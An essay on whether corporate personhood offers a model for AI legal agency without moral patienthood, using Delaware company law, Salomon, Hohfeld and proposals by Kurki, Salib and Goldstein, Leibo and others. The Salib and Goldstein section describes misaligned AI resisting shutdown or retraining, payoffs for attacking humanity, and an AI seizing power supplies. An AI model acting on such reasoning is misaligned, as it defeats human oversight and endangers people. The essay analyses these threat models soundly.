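# Corporate personhood as a model for AI: legal agency without moral patienthood

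## What corporate personhood is, and what a corporation lacks

Corporate personhood is the legal rule that a company can hold rights and duties in its own name, apart from the people who own it, run it or work for it. Lawyers call anything the law treats this way a legal person, whether human or not. A human being is also a natural person, someone whose basic rights the law recognises rather than creates. The law creates a company's rights, since the company itself begins with a filing at a government office.

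Some lawyers and philosophers now treat the company as a precedent for artificial intelligence. A company can own a building and go to court although it feels nothing. An AI agent, a program that pursues goals over many steps with little supervision, could perhaps have the same legal abilities without anyone first settling whether it feels anything. How well the precedent applies to AI depends on what a company gains by becoming a legal person and what it still lacks.

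### One company, from its lease to its dissolution

Suppose two sisters set up a bakery as a Delaware corporation, Harbor Bakery, Inc. Delaware is a fair example because 67.7 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, are incorporated there, according to the State of Delaware's *Facts and Myths*.

Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, one person can form a corporation alone, and so can another corporation. The founder files a certificate listing the company's name, its registered office and agent, its purpose, the shares it may issue, and the founder's name and address. The stated purpose can simply be to engage in any lawful activity. The company exists as a "body corporate" from the date of filing (FindLaw, *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 106*). It continues indefinitely unless the certificate sets an end date.

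A corporation gets a standard set of powers when it is formed, even if its founders don't write them down. The Delaware Code lists eighteen. The most important allow the corporation to own, lease, sell and mortgage property, make contracts, borrow money, and sue and be sued in its own name. It also has perpetual succession, which means that it remains the same company when its owners change.

The bakery now rents a shop. One sister signs the lease as an officer of the company, so the company becomes the tenant, with the right to occupy the shop and the duty to pay rent. If she sells her shares the following year, the lease continues. The landlord has to pursue the company for overdue rent, unless he got a personal guarantee from the sisters at the start.

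Then a customer breaks a tooth on a stone in a loaf and sues. The company is the defendant and pays any damages from its own property. If that property runs out, the sisters lose what they invested, but the customer cannot take their savings. Under this rule, called limited liability, a company's owners are not responsible for its debts beyond what they invested. The company itself still owes its debts in full. Owners remain liable for their own conduct, so if one sister carelessly let the stone into the dough, the customer can sue her personally.

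Years later the sisters decide to close the company. The board passes a resolution, the holders of a majority of the shares approve it, and the company files a certificate of dissolution. Under the Delaware Code, the company continues to exist as a corporation for three years after dissolution, or longer if the Court of Chancery (Delaware's court for company matters) orders it. During that time it can defend lawsuits, sell its property and pay its debts, but it cannot go on selling bread. It must pay or provide for creditors' claims before the sisters receive anything. If an unpaid claim turns up after the company has properly distributed the money, each sister is liable for no more than her proportional share of the claim or the amount she received, whichever is less.

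A company can keep some legal existence even after it is dissolved. In *Anderson v. Krafft Murphy* (2013), the Delaware Supreme Court considered asbestos claims against a dissolved company that had finished winding up but whose insurance policies still had money left, as the National Law Review explains. The court held that such policies can still count as the company's property, and that Delaware's dissolution statutes set no general time limit on claims by outsiders. In lawsuits begun after the winding-up period, however, the company could act only through a court-appointed receiver or trustee. Such a person could similarly manage the bakery's remaining duties after the bakery was dissolved.

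### Where the separation comes from

The idea is much older than the business corporation. Roman law let towns and certain associations, the *collegia*, hold rights as bodies, and medieval church lawyers used the notion of a fictional person to let a monastery own land even though its monks had vowed poverty. In England, the judge Edward Coke remarked in the *Case of Sutton's Hospital* (1612), which concerned a charitable foundation, that corporations have no souls. The Dutch East India Company, chartered in 1602, brought the form to large-scale trade. Its investors could sell their shares to one another, and in time they could no longer withdraw their capital, so the company no longer depended on any of them staying.

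In *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made clear how complete the separation is. Aron Salomon had made boots for over thirty years. His sons worked for him and kept pressing him for a share of the business, and in 1892 he sold it to a new company. The Companies Act of 1862 required seven members, so his wife, a daughter and four sons took one share each, and Salomon held the other 20,001. He also took £10,000 of the price as debentures, which are written debts secured on the company's assets that put their holder ahead of ordinary creditors.

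Strikes and a slump in the boot trade ruined the company within about a year. A lender who held the debentures as security got his money back from the sale of the assets. Salomon claimed the remaining £1,055 or so as the person entitled to the rest of the debentures. That would leave nothing for the ordinary creditors, whom the company owed £7,733. The liquidator, who was winding up the company, argued that Salomon should pay them himself.

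The trial judge agreed. In his view the company was merely Salomon under another name, employed as his agent, so Salomon had to cover the debts it ran up for him. The Court of Appeal reached the same result for a different reason, calling the whole arrangement a scheme contrary to the true meaning of the Act. The Lords reversed both decisions. Lord Halsbury pointed out that the trial judge's reasoning was inconsistent, because the company could be Salomon's agent only if it was a legal entity, and if it was, the business belonged to it and not to Salomon. Lord Macnaghten stated the rule in a phrase that company lawyers still use, that the company is "a different person altogether" from those who formed it, even if it has the same managers as the old business and pays its profits to the same people.

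One of the appeal judges had wanted the seven members to have "a mind and a will of their own", but the Lords found no such requirement in the statute. It required seven members with at least one share each, and Salomon had them. Lord Davey thought that Parliament had probably not foreseen such a company, but he would not add a condition that the text lacked. Creditors could have protected themselves by looking up who held the shares before giving credit, though that may have been little consolation to them afterward.

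*Salomon v Salomon & Co Ltd* is still in regular use. The Financial Remedies Journal's page on the case links it to English family-court judgments from 2025 and 2026, including one on whether a wife's promise to cover her former husband's losses also covered a company's losses.

### The kinds of right a company has

"Right" is an imprecise word for what the bakery holds. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished four components that combine to form most familiar rights, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his scheme is now widely accepted. Each component describes a relation between two parties, so each has a counterpart for the other party.

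| Component | What the holder has | Position of the other party | The bakery's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone else owes it something | A duty | The landlord must let it occupy the shop |
| Liberty (Hohfeld's "privilege") | It has no duty to refrain from an act | No claim that it refrain | It may sell bread at whatever price it likes |
| Power | It can change legal relations | Exposure to that change | By selling an oven, it makes the buyer the owner |
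| Immunity | Someone else cannot change its legal position | No power to make the change | The landlord cannot raise the rent mid-lease on his own decision |

The components occur separately more often than one might expect. The bakery is at liberty to trade in the high street, but it has no claim that customers keep coming. A rival can open next door and take all its business without violating any right. Hohfeld complained that judges kept inferring claims from liberties, as though a freedom to do something always came with a duty on everyone else not to interfere. Whether there should be such a duty is a separate question that needs its own argument.

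Hohfeld sorted rights by their form, but the dispute about AI is also about what rights are for. The bakery's claim that nobody break into the shop has the same form as a child's claim that nobody hit her, though the two serve different purposes. A coarser division into liberties and protections therefore helps. *Liberties*, in a wide sense, are the legal freedoms and powers to act, such as owning, contracting and suing, together with the claims that make these useful (a power to contract would be of little use if no court enforced the contract). *Protections* are legal barriers against being harmed, owned or destroyed, which the holder has for its own sake.

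A natural person has both liberties and protections. The bakery has many liberties, but its protections don't cover harm its owners choose to do. Burglars must keep out and the landlord cannot rewrite the lease, but the sisters who own the company can sell it to a competitor. Once the creditors are provided for, they can also strip it of everything valuable and vote to dissolve it, because it has no claim of its own to go on existing. A court can also revoke a corporation's charter at the request of the state. Some cases are hard to classify, especially the constitutional rights of American corporations. But the rough division captures why the corporate precedent attracts some writers on AI and worries others, which is that a corporation has extensive abilities to act but no standing to object to its own end.

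### Three accounts of what a corporation is

Jurists have long disagreed about what sort of thing holds these rights. Their answers fall into three groups, and each suggests a different view of whose interests a company's rights serve.

The oldest theory of corporate personhood treats the corporation as a legal fiction, or an "artificial entity". On this account, the state creates the corporation for a purpose, and the corporation has only the capacities the state gives it. Its rights serve whatever the legislature hoped to achieve, such as investment, railways or the upkeep of a hospital. If a right stops serving that purpose, it is no longer justified, and the legislature can cut it back without wronging the corporation.

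In a second family of theories, a corporation is a collection of its members, bound together largely by contract. "The company owns the shop" is shorthand for a complicated statement about what the members may do with the shop, and the interests at stake are the members' own. Writers disagree about who counts as a member. Some include only the shareholders, while others add employees, customers or the surrounding community. This matters because a right that serves shareholders may be bad for the staff.

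According to the third account, a corporation is a real entity, distinct from the sum of its members, and the law merely recognises that it exists. Some early defenders made this sound mystical by writing of companies as having ambitions and a sense of duty. A more sober version is that an organisation can be what philosophers call a group agent, which forms judgments and pursues goals as a unit. Suppose the bakery has three directors and a policy of opening a second shop if demand is rising and the bank will lend, but not otherwise. The first director believes both things, the second believes only that demand is rising, and the third believes only that the bank will lend. Each proposition wins by two votes to one, so the policy commits the company to opening the shop, although only the first director would open it going by her own beliefs.

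If a company is real in that sense, its rights could in principle serve its own interests, but only if it can be better or worse off in a way that matters to it. The example shows that the company can have a plan most of its directors do not share. It gives no reason to think that the plan's failure would matter to the company.

Courts have not chosen among the three accounts. In *Salomon*, Lord Halsbury called the company an "artificial creation of the Legislature", which fits the fiction theory, but went on to treat it "like any other independent person", which is closer to the real entity theory. The decision clearly counts against only a crude version of the second account, since the Lords refused to see the company as Salomon and his family under another name. The philosopher John Dewey argued in the 1920s that no theory of the corporation's nature settles which rights it should have,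 and that one should look at the consequences of granting them. This seems right for the legal powers in the bakery's story, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the bakery's own good counts among those consequences.

### Why most writers deny that a company can be harmed

That last question belongs to moral philosophy, which distinguishes moral agents from moral patients. Adult humans are both. A moral agent can bear responsibility for what it does because it can recognise reasons for and against an act, including moral reasons, and act on them. A moral patient can be wronged for its own sake. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. Agency that isn't moral requires only the capacity to hold goals and representations of the world and to act on them, which a wasp might have.

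A company is arguably an agent, perhaps even a moral one. Its board can take advice on whether a practice is dishonest and stop it for that reason. Most philosophers nevertheless deny that a company is a moral patient, usually because they think it lacks sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The sisters and their staff have such experiences, but nothing in the way the bakery works suggests that it has experiences of its own. When the company sends a letter saying it "regrets" an error, the only feeling involved may be the embarrassment of the person who wrote it.

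Without experience, it is hard to see how the company could have a welfare, meaning that its life could go well or badly for it. If welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, the company cannot have one. Another common view is that welfare consists of goods such as friendship, knowledge and enjoyment, most of which a company seems unlikely to have. The view that one's life goes well when one's desires are fulfilled is harder to deal with, because the bakery has goals, which somewhat resemble desires. Defenders of the standard position reply that a desire bears on welfare only if it belongs to someone who can care about the outcome. Otherwise, they argue, any device with a target state, such as a thermostat, would have a welfare.

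On the usual analysis, when people say that a fire or a false rumour "hurt the company", they are describing harms to people. The fire cost the sisters money, put the staff out of work for a month and left a supplier with an unpaid bill. The law combines these harms into one lawsuit because that is more convenient than dozens. A court may award damages to the company as the owner of the ovens, but a company can own ovens without being able to suffer from their loss.

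A company that nobody depends on is a cleaner test of whether a corporation can be harmed. Under the Delaware Code, if a corporation has issued no shares or never started business, a majority of its founders or directors can end it by filing a certificate. They must confirm, where applicable, that any debts are paid and that unspent capital has been returned to those who put it in. Hardly anyone would think this procedure overlooks a harm to the corporation itself.

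The rules for ending a working company follow the same pattern. Shareholders vote, claimants get notice, and the state collects its franchise tax. If the company asks the court to set money aside for claims that may arise only years later, the court can appoint a guardian ad litem, a representative for those who cannot speak for themselves in a case. The guardian presumably represents people who do not yet know that they will have a claim. The procedure doesn't require anyone to argue that dissolution would be bad for the company. This fits the view that a company has no interest of its own in surviving, but doesn't prove it, since the law has overlooked victims before.

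The analysis does not account for everything that can go wrong for a company. If the bakery's plan for a second shop fails, but insurance covers the sisters and the staff find better jobs elsewhere, no person is worse off, yet the company has still failed to get what it was organised to get. Most writers call this a setback to the company's goals but not a harm. They assume that frustrated goals count morally only where someone minds, and the philosophers who think that organisations have moral status reject that assumption.

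## The case for giving non-sentient AI a corporate kind of personhood

A corporation like Harbor Bakery can sign a lease and pay for a customer's broken tooth even though, on the usual view, nothing that happens to it is good or bad for it. The lawyers and philosophers who want a similar status for AI agents start from this precedent. They do not claim that AI agents have feelings, and they would rather not wait for an answer to that question.

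### The argument in premises

These writers stress different parts of the case, but its core comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Corporations hold legal liberties, such as owning, contracting and suing, although they have no welfare.
2. They qualify for these liberties because they can act and answer in law, and because their legal status is useful to people.
3. Some AI agents can act and answer in law too, or could if the law let them, and giving them the status would also be useful.
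4. Therefore an AI agent can qualify for the same liberties without being sentient.

The claim that corporations have liberties but no welfare is nearly a plain description of the law. This one counterexample is enough to show that legal personhood does not require sentience. But companies might owe their status to some other feature that AI agents lack.

The argument therefore depends most on why corporations qualify. It works only if being able to act and answer in law, and being useful, are together enough. Someone can agree that the bakery feels nothing and still think that the law lets it own ovens only because two sisters run their business through it. If so, the precedent wouldn't support personhood for an AI with nobody behind it. The American law professor Lawrence Solum discussed this objection as early as 1992.

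The premise about AI agents is partly a prediction about technology and partly a point about institutions. No AI agent today has property of its own from which to pay damages, but the bakery wouldn't either if Delaware law had not given it a name, a registered office and the power to own things. So the fact that AI agents cannot yet be held legally liable is a weak objection. Whether the threat of a penalty would change what they do is a separate question.

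The argument justifies personhood partly by its usefulness to people, so a legislature that refused to grant it would not wrong the AI. The legislature could also withdraw the status if it stopped being useful. In this respect the argument resembles the old fiction theory of the corporation.

### What it takes to be an agent

Something must be able to act before it can act in law. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent must represent how things are, have goals (states that encode how things should be), and be able to act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in light of its representations. Having experiences is not among the conditions.

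The bakery meets these conditions. Its accounts and board resolutions represent demand as rising and the bank as willing to lend. Its policy sets opening a second shop as a goal, and it acts when an officer signs the lease. As in the earlier example of the three votes, these states belong to the company and not just to the people involved.

Now suppose the bakery hands its flour buying to an AI agent. The agent tracks stock, prices and late deliveries, and its goal is to keep the storeroom full within a monthly budget. When one mill fails to deliver, the agent finds another. If it instead sent the same order every Monday whatever happened, there would be little reason to credit it with goals.

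List tentatively argued that AI systems, like corporate entities, might hold limited rights and legal personhood under certain conditions. But his three conditions for agency are a low bar for that status. Even a thermostat, which nobody wants to give property rights, meets them, because it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the boiler on.

Contracting requires more. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki (2019), in *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, argues that a contract with an AI makes sense if the other party can rely on the AI to adjust its later behaviour to the contract. The flour agent would have to treat a promise to buy ten sacks in March as a reason to set money aside for March. It would not need any conscious understanding of the promise. Kurki allows that a *moral* contract might require real mental states, but he thinks a legal one certainly does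 not.

### Personhood in separable parts

An AI agent that could keep a contract would not need all the other rights of a person. On Kurki's account, legal personhood is a cluster of separate legal positions, or "incidents", and an entity can have some without the others. These incidents include owning property, making contracts, being liable for wrongs, having basic protections and not being anyone's property.

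This conflicts with the common definition, which counts anything with a legal right or duty as a legal person. Kurki imagines a legislature that comes to believe household robots feel pain and passes a Robot Welfare Act against gratuitous cruelty. If the robots do matter for their own sake, the Act gives them rights. But people still buy and sell them, and Kurki doubts that we should call them legal persons. The law likewise forbids cruelty to animals without calling them legal persons.

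Kurki divides the incidents of legal personhood into passive and active ones. A newborn baby is a purely passive legal person because others owe it duties and it does not have to do anything to benefit from them. Active personhood involves bearing duties and exercising legal competences, such as the ability to bind oneself by signing a contract. Only an AI of "ultimate value", his term for mattering for one's own sake, could be a purely passive person, but an AI without such value could still be an active one.

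The incidents of legal personhood that matter for commerce are ownership, legal competences and special rights (roughly, claims that arise from particular dealings such as a sale). A legislature might grant these to an AI to make trade more efficient or to decide who bears a loss. According to Kurki, this would not imply that the AI has any value of its own.

He then asks how separate the AI's property is from its owner's in any such arrangement, and how free the AI is to act without supervision. When an investment bank uses an AI to trade shares, every trade is the bank's. If the bank instead set up a subsidiary for the AI to run, the subsidiary would bear its own debts, but the bank could end the arrangement at any time. Kurki compares this to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave managed and traded with while the master kept the title to it and risked no more than its value. He does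 not think that running such a subsidiary would make the AI a legal person, but he thinks an AI would become one if it gained complete and irrevocable control of a company with no owners left. He takes that last case from the law professor Shawn Bayern and does not vouch for whether American law permits it.

The commercial incidents raise a puzzle because a contract gives each side a claim against the other, and Kurki holds that normally only beings of ultimate value can have claims. He answers with the example of a property tycoon whom nobody will deal with in the district where he owns land. The tycoon sets up a company to promote business there, gives it money and puts an AI permanently in charge. Elisabeth then signs a contract to pay the company $5,000. If she fails to pay, the tycoon may lose a little, but so may every other landowner in the district. Only the company's purpose suffers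 directly. The claim therefore belongs to the company, and the AI can hold it as administrator of a project that a human thought worth setting up.

This solution depends on the AI sticking to the project. If a programming error led it to use the company's money in ways that harmed everyone, including the tycoon, there would no longer be a human purpose behind its claims. Kurki says a court that still enforced the contracts would have to treat the AI as the holder of the claims, since otherwise the other parties would owe their debts to nobody. But he adds that the legal system would probably be making a moral mistake. The argument in premises therefore has to require that an AI remain useful after it is registered.

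### Trade as an alternative to conflict

Kurki explains how the law could grant the commercial incidents alone, but deliberately takes no side on whether it should. The most detailed argument for granting them is in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher. They consider AI systems much more capable than the flour agent. These systems outperform people at most economically valuable work and can anticipate what others will do. Salib and Goldstein assume that the systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals people do not want, and that they might win a conflict with humanity but could not be sure of it.

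Under present law, such a system would be the property of the company that made it. The company would have good reason to shut it down or retrain it, since an AI whose goals overlap 40 per cent with its owner's is worth less than a replacement whose goals overlap 80 per cent. The AI would therefore have reason to resist. Threatening it with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down or retrained.

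Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AI, in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack aims to disable the other side permanently. Attacks by humans include shutting the AI down, retraining it and controlling it totally.

| Without rights | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
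| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Only the relative sizes of the numbers matter. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could model the situation, but they choose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

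Giving the AI a protection, such as a right against deletion, might calm the conflict. In this version, humans choose between exploiting the AI and leaving it alone, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying. Salib and Goldstein suppose that the right raises the AI's payoff from obeying an exploitative owner to 1,500 and leaves humans with 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by attacking, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so humans exploit the AI and it obeys, which is peaceful but unpleasant.

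It is also fragile. Suppose that a one-sided attack brings 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans must still give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, but they then end up with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. In that case, no amount of protection produces a stable peace. The AI also has reason to doubt the promise, because any gain for the AI is an equal loss for humans.

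People and AI can both gain from trade. The AI might want computing time, and people might want a vaccine. Without courts, each side does best to take what it was promised and give nothing in return, so neither bothers to make a deal. If courts award damages for breach, a side whose partner performs gets a payoff of 3 for keeping the deal and 2 for breaking it, so both have reason to keep it. To make contracts worth having, Salib and Goldstein would also give the AI the right to own property, since otherwise anyone could take its earnings, and the right to sue for wrongful harm, since otherwise people could back their offers with threats to destroy it. They do not rely on a contract in which each side promises never to attack, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

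Because trade can continue and an attack ends the game, gains of 3 per round can add up to more than the 5,000 from an attack. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has gained 5,001.

| With property and contract rights | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

An AI now does best to trade if it expects humans to trade, but it still does best to attack first if it expects them to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that peace and war are both stable outcomes, and they argue that writing rights into law would help by signalling which one humans intend. The more each side expects to gain from trade, the less certain it needs to be that the other will trade. On the figures in the table, if trade is worth only slightly more than 5,000, a side should trade only when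 it is almost certain that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, anything better than a one-in-six chance is enough.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only if the players are very patient. If each round is worth a fraction *d* of the round before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, a player could discount the future by nearly 20 per cent a year and still prefer to trade. With one trade a week, the limit is about 3 per cent a year. The payoffs are only illustrative, so this doesn't refute the model. But an AI that expected to lose its rights soon would have a reason to discount heavily, which counts against making its legal status easy to revoke.

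These calculations apply whether or not the AI feels anything. The model needs only an AI that pursues goals and responds to incentives, which people can observe more directly than consciousness. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest that even writers who worry about AI suffering should emphasize it less when they argue for rights. Their precedent is the corporation, which is also a non-human agent whose goals differ from people's. They support a right to sue for wrongful harm because trade would not work without it, so under the division used earlier, it counts as a liberty even though it resembles a protection.

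The most serious objection to the model is that AI systems may have no reason to keep trading with people once they can do every job better, in which case the table without rights would apply again. Salib and Goldstein reply with comparative advantage. Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice still hires Betty, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI whose main goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better, so that it could spend its computing power on primes.

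The reply works only if the AI is short of something that people do not use up. An AI short of specialised computer chips may go on hiring people, since they can live without chips. But if it is short of energy, which people need to survive, Salib and Goldstein concede that its incentive would be to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Comparative advantage also shows only that trade is better than no trade. An AI strong enough to take what it wanted with almost no effort or risk would compare trade with theft, and they agree that its incentives to cooperate would then disappear. So the model supports commercial rights for a middle range of AI systems, and nobody knows how wide that range is.

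Salib and Goldstein would also withhold several rights that people have. They think rights to privacy, self-improvement and reproduction (for an AI, copying itself) would make conflict more likely. They take no firm position on political rights. The law could also let an AI hold property and make contracts only as long as it doesn't use its wealth to become more dangerous to people.

### Two proposals with conditions attached

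A more modest reason for AI personhood is that people harmed by an AI may need a defendant. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers. It keeps running after its owner dies, and years later it harms someone, who can find nobody to sue.

These researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, point out that maritime law solved a similar problem long ago. A ship's owner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. They suggest that courts could treat an ownerless AI similarly, by seizing its working capital or "arresting" its software. The AI would mainly have duties, and whatever rights it needed to carry them out. They describe this as "sanctionability without suffrage", and say the AI could make contracts without any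 assumption that it is conscious.

Their main practical condition is that the AI be addressable, meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and hold it to its obligations. A company is addressable through its registration and registered agent. An AI might also register with an authority, or it might use a cryptographic identity. List's conditions leave open whether ten copies of the flour agent, negotiating with ten mills, count as one buyer or ten, and a register could settle that.

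Leibo and colleagues would allow quite different bundles of rights and duties in other cases. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, recognising it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have duties as its guardians. The researchers imagine an AI that has looked after a community's history and language for generations, and that the community comes to see in a similar way. This AI would mostly have rights, because the community would owe it care. The AI would not have to pass a test of consciousness or rationality in either case, because personhood would depend on what the community decided to recognise.

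The ship example supports the argument in premises fairly well, because it shows the law holding a thing answerable for purely practical reasons. But Leibo and colleagues extend this account to human beings, whose personhood they also regard as a status that communities confer. The corporate precedent doesn't require that view of human personhood. Someone who thinks the law creates a company's rights but only recognises a child's can still support letting an AI agent make contracts.

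In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026), an independent researcher who runs a project on AI rights, distinguishes moral status from legal agency. Moral status concerns what people owe to a being, while legal agency concerns how the law assigns responsibility. Animals may have moral status without legal agency, and he considers corporations to have legal agency without moral status. He proposes legal agency for advanced AI systems while leaving their moral status open.

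His scheme uses two companies, probably in Cyprus or Malta. An AI runs the daily business of an operating company, which can make contracts, hold assets and sell services. A holding company, controlled by a human, owns the operating company, bears ultimate liability, and can veto its decisions or shut the AI down.

The operating company's articles would bar it from weapons work and require it to publish quarterly reports and submit to an annual outside audit. It would keep half of its net profit in the business and spend the other half on research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance, including the possible recognition of artificial entities. A breach of criminal law or a serious security failure would suspend the AI's control at once, and the holding company would take over. Brensing says a pilot is under development.

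He also lists eleven features, all functional, that would make an AI system a candidate. The three that matter most to him are that the system sets its own intermediate goals, that it plans over long periods, and that its actions have real consequences that no single person directly causes.

This arrangement is close to the bank's subsidiary on Kurki's two questions. The operating company's property is only partly separate, and someone else can overrule the AI that runs it. Brensing acknowledges that the company, not the AI, is the legal person. His proposal is therefore easy to try under existing law, but it is a weak test of whether an AI could hold the commercial incidents itself.

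His two reasons for acting now only partly support the scheme. First, he argues for precaution, because denying moral relevance to a being that has it would be worse than granting it to one that lacks it. But a company that can sign contracts does little for an AI that might suffer, since the holding company can still switch it off. Second, harm caused by autonomous systems may leave nobody clearly responsible, and the scheme would help by showing a victim whom to sue. But much of that help would come from the holding company and the person who controls it, and a legislature could make them liable without giving the AI a company to run.

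## The objection that corporations always have people behind them

Brensing's scheme kept a human in charge of the holding company, and many lawyers would say that this human makes the arrangement acceptable. On their view, a company's rights are a way for people to act together. Two sisters could rent a shop, buy ovens and borrow money jointly without forming a company. If they form Harbor Bakery, Inc., the landlord no longer has to deal with both of them and the business can outlast either one, but each right the company holds still serves a human being. The rights of an AI agent that acts for nobody would not, so these lawyers would conclude that the corporate precedent is irrelevant to it.

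People who raise this objection can accept that a company feels nothing, and even that it is a group agent. In the earlier example of the three votes, the bakery adopted a plan that only one director would have chosen, but it did so by counting the directors' votes. They argue that corporations qualify for their legal status because they are useful to the particular people behind them, not merely because they are useful and can act and answer in law.

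### What "behind" means

People can stand behind a company in at least three ways. They decide for it, as when an officer signs the lease. They benefit from it, as when the sisters take the profits. And they can be punished, or at least made to pay, for what they do in its business, as when the customer with the broken tooth sues the sister who carelessly let a stone into the dough.

In the sisters' small bakery, the same two people make the decisions, receive the benefits and bear the punishment, so it is easy to treat the three roles as one. In other corporations, different people can fill them. Many American non-profit corporations have no members or shareholders. A board makes the decisions, and strangers benefit, such as the patients of a hospital. Someone with ten shares in a large company benefits from it but decides almost nothing. Limited liability also weakens the link between benefit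 and punishment, since the sisters can take profits for years and still keep their savings when the company cannot pay a debt.

The law requires corporations to have some human decision-makers. In Delaware, every director must be a natural person, though the legislature could change that rule. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that the law could make AI a legal person, as it once did with firms, so that an AI could serve as a director, officer or partner in its own right. But he has in mind a future AI with self-awareness, which agency-only personhood doesn't require.

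### Solum's trustee

The best-known test of whether people have to make the decisions is a thought experiment about trusts. In a trust, a trustee holds and manages property for a beneficiary, on terms set by whoever provided the property. American law allows governments and corporations to be trustees, so a trustee need not be human. But Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, did not think this settled whether a computer program could be a trustee, because corporations have human directors and chief executives.

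He imagined a program taking over the work in three stages. At first it places investments, pays the beneficiaries and files the tax return, while a human trustee makes the final investment decisions and checks that the program follows the trust's terms. Later the program becomes a better investor than any human, and people who set up trusts start to require the trustee to follow its advice. One trustee can now look after thousands of trusts, mostly by signing what the program prepares. Finally, someone setting up a trust names the program as trustee, perhaps to save the human trustee's fee or because human trustees sometimes embezzle.

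One worry about this last step is that the program could not compensate anyone for a careless investment. Solum replied that the program could buy insurance, possibly for less than a human trustee would pay. Insurance might not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and Solum did not resolve the problem of how to punish a program. He noted that corporations raise a similar problem.

Solum discussed at greater length the objection that a program would lack judgment. Suppose a trust instructs its trustee to buy bonds of the Imperial Russian government, and a revolutionary government then repudiates them. A court would direct a human trustee to stop buying, but a program might continue because the price had fallen. A program might also have to be fair between a beneficiary who needs more income now and another who will inherit what is left, or decide whether to settle a lawsuit. American law had no separate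 class of trustee for simple trusts, so Solum concluded that a program would have to handle all of these tasks before existing law could accept it as a trustee. The law could create a more limited status, but he would deny even that to a program that could not respond when the trust was unexpectedly sued.

An obvious remedy is to name a human who takes over when there is trouble. Solum thought we should still call the program the real trustee, not this human, if the program runs thousands of trusts and hands over a few decisions, or none. He compared this to a father who makes a friend the trustee for his children and agrees with the friend that someone else will step in if there is a lawsuit. No lawsuit comes, and the friend manages the trust to the end. Nobody would say that the real trustee was some unidentified lawyer who never heard of the trust.

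This seems right, and it counts against the claim that people must decide for a legal person, because someone who would have decided in an emergency has not actually decided anything. But the example does not show that a legal person can exist without people who benefit. A trust is a way of holding property for somebody else, so the AI trustee has people behind it in that sense from the start.

Solum also uses the corporate analogy differently in the two halves of his essay. While discussing trustees, he compares an AI's owners and programmers with a corporation's shareholders and directors, and suggests that the two cases may differ less than they seem to. This comparison helps only an AI that has an owner. Later he imagines an AI that claims constitutional rights for its own sake, including the right not to be owned, and he drops the analogy. A corporation, he argues, may be only a "placeholder"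 for the rights of natural persons, since shareholders bear the loss if the government takes a company's land without paying. On this view, the constitutional rights of corporations give no positive support to similar rights for AI, though Solum notes that other writers dispute this account of corporations.

The two positions are compatible. The AI trustee gets legal powers because they are convenient for people, while the AI claimant seeks protection for itself. Agency-only personhood is much closer to the trustee's case, so the point that corporations are placeholders for people does not defeat it, but it limits how much anyone can infer from the corporate precedent.

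### Legal persons that nobody can hold to account

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make them responsible for damage they caused. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant wrote a reply the same year. Bryson still opposes the idea in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026).

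Bryson and her two co-authors accepted that legal systems could make a robot a legal person, as they have done with companies, rivers and temple idols. Whether they should depends on how the change would affect the people and companies the law already recognises, and Bryson and her co-authors saw mostly danger. The law can easily give a robot duties on paper, but victims also need a court that will hear them, a defendant with money, and some way of reaching the people responsible if the money is gone.

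Their main warning comes from the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that tried to control the world market in tin. It had its own legal personality and borrowed heavily. When the price of tin collapsed in 1985, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states in the English courts and lost, because their contracts were with the Council, not with its members. Judges can disregard a company and hold its owners liable, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they rarely do, and the House of Lords found no rule that allowed it to hold the member states liable.

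The United Nations is the opposite case, with plenty of money but little exposure to lawsuits. In 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that the UN was a legal person that could bring claims against states. It took another half-century to confirm that the UN could also bear responsibility for its own breaches, and people it has harmed still have no reliable way to sue it.

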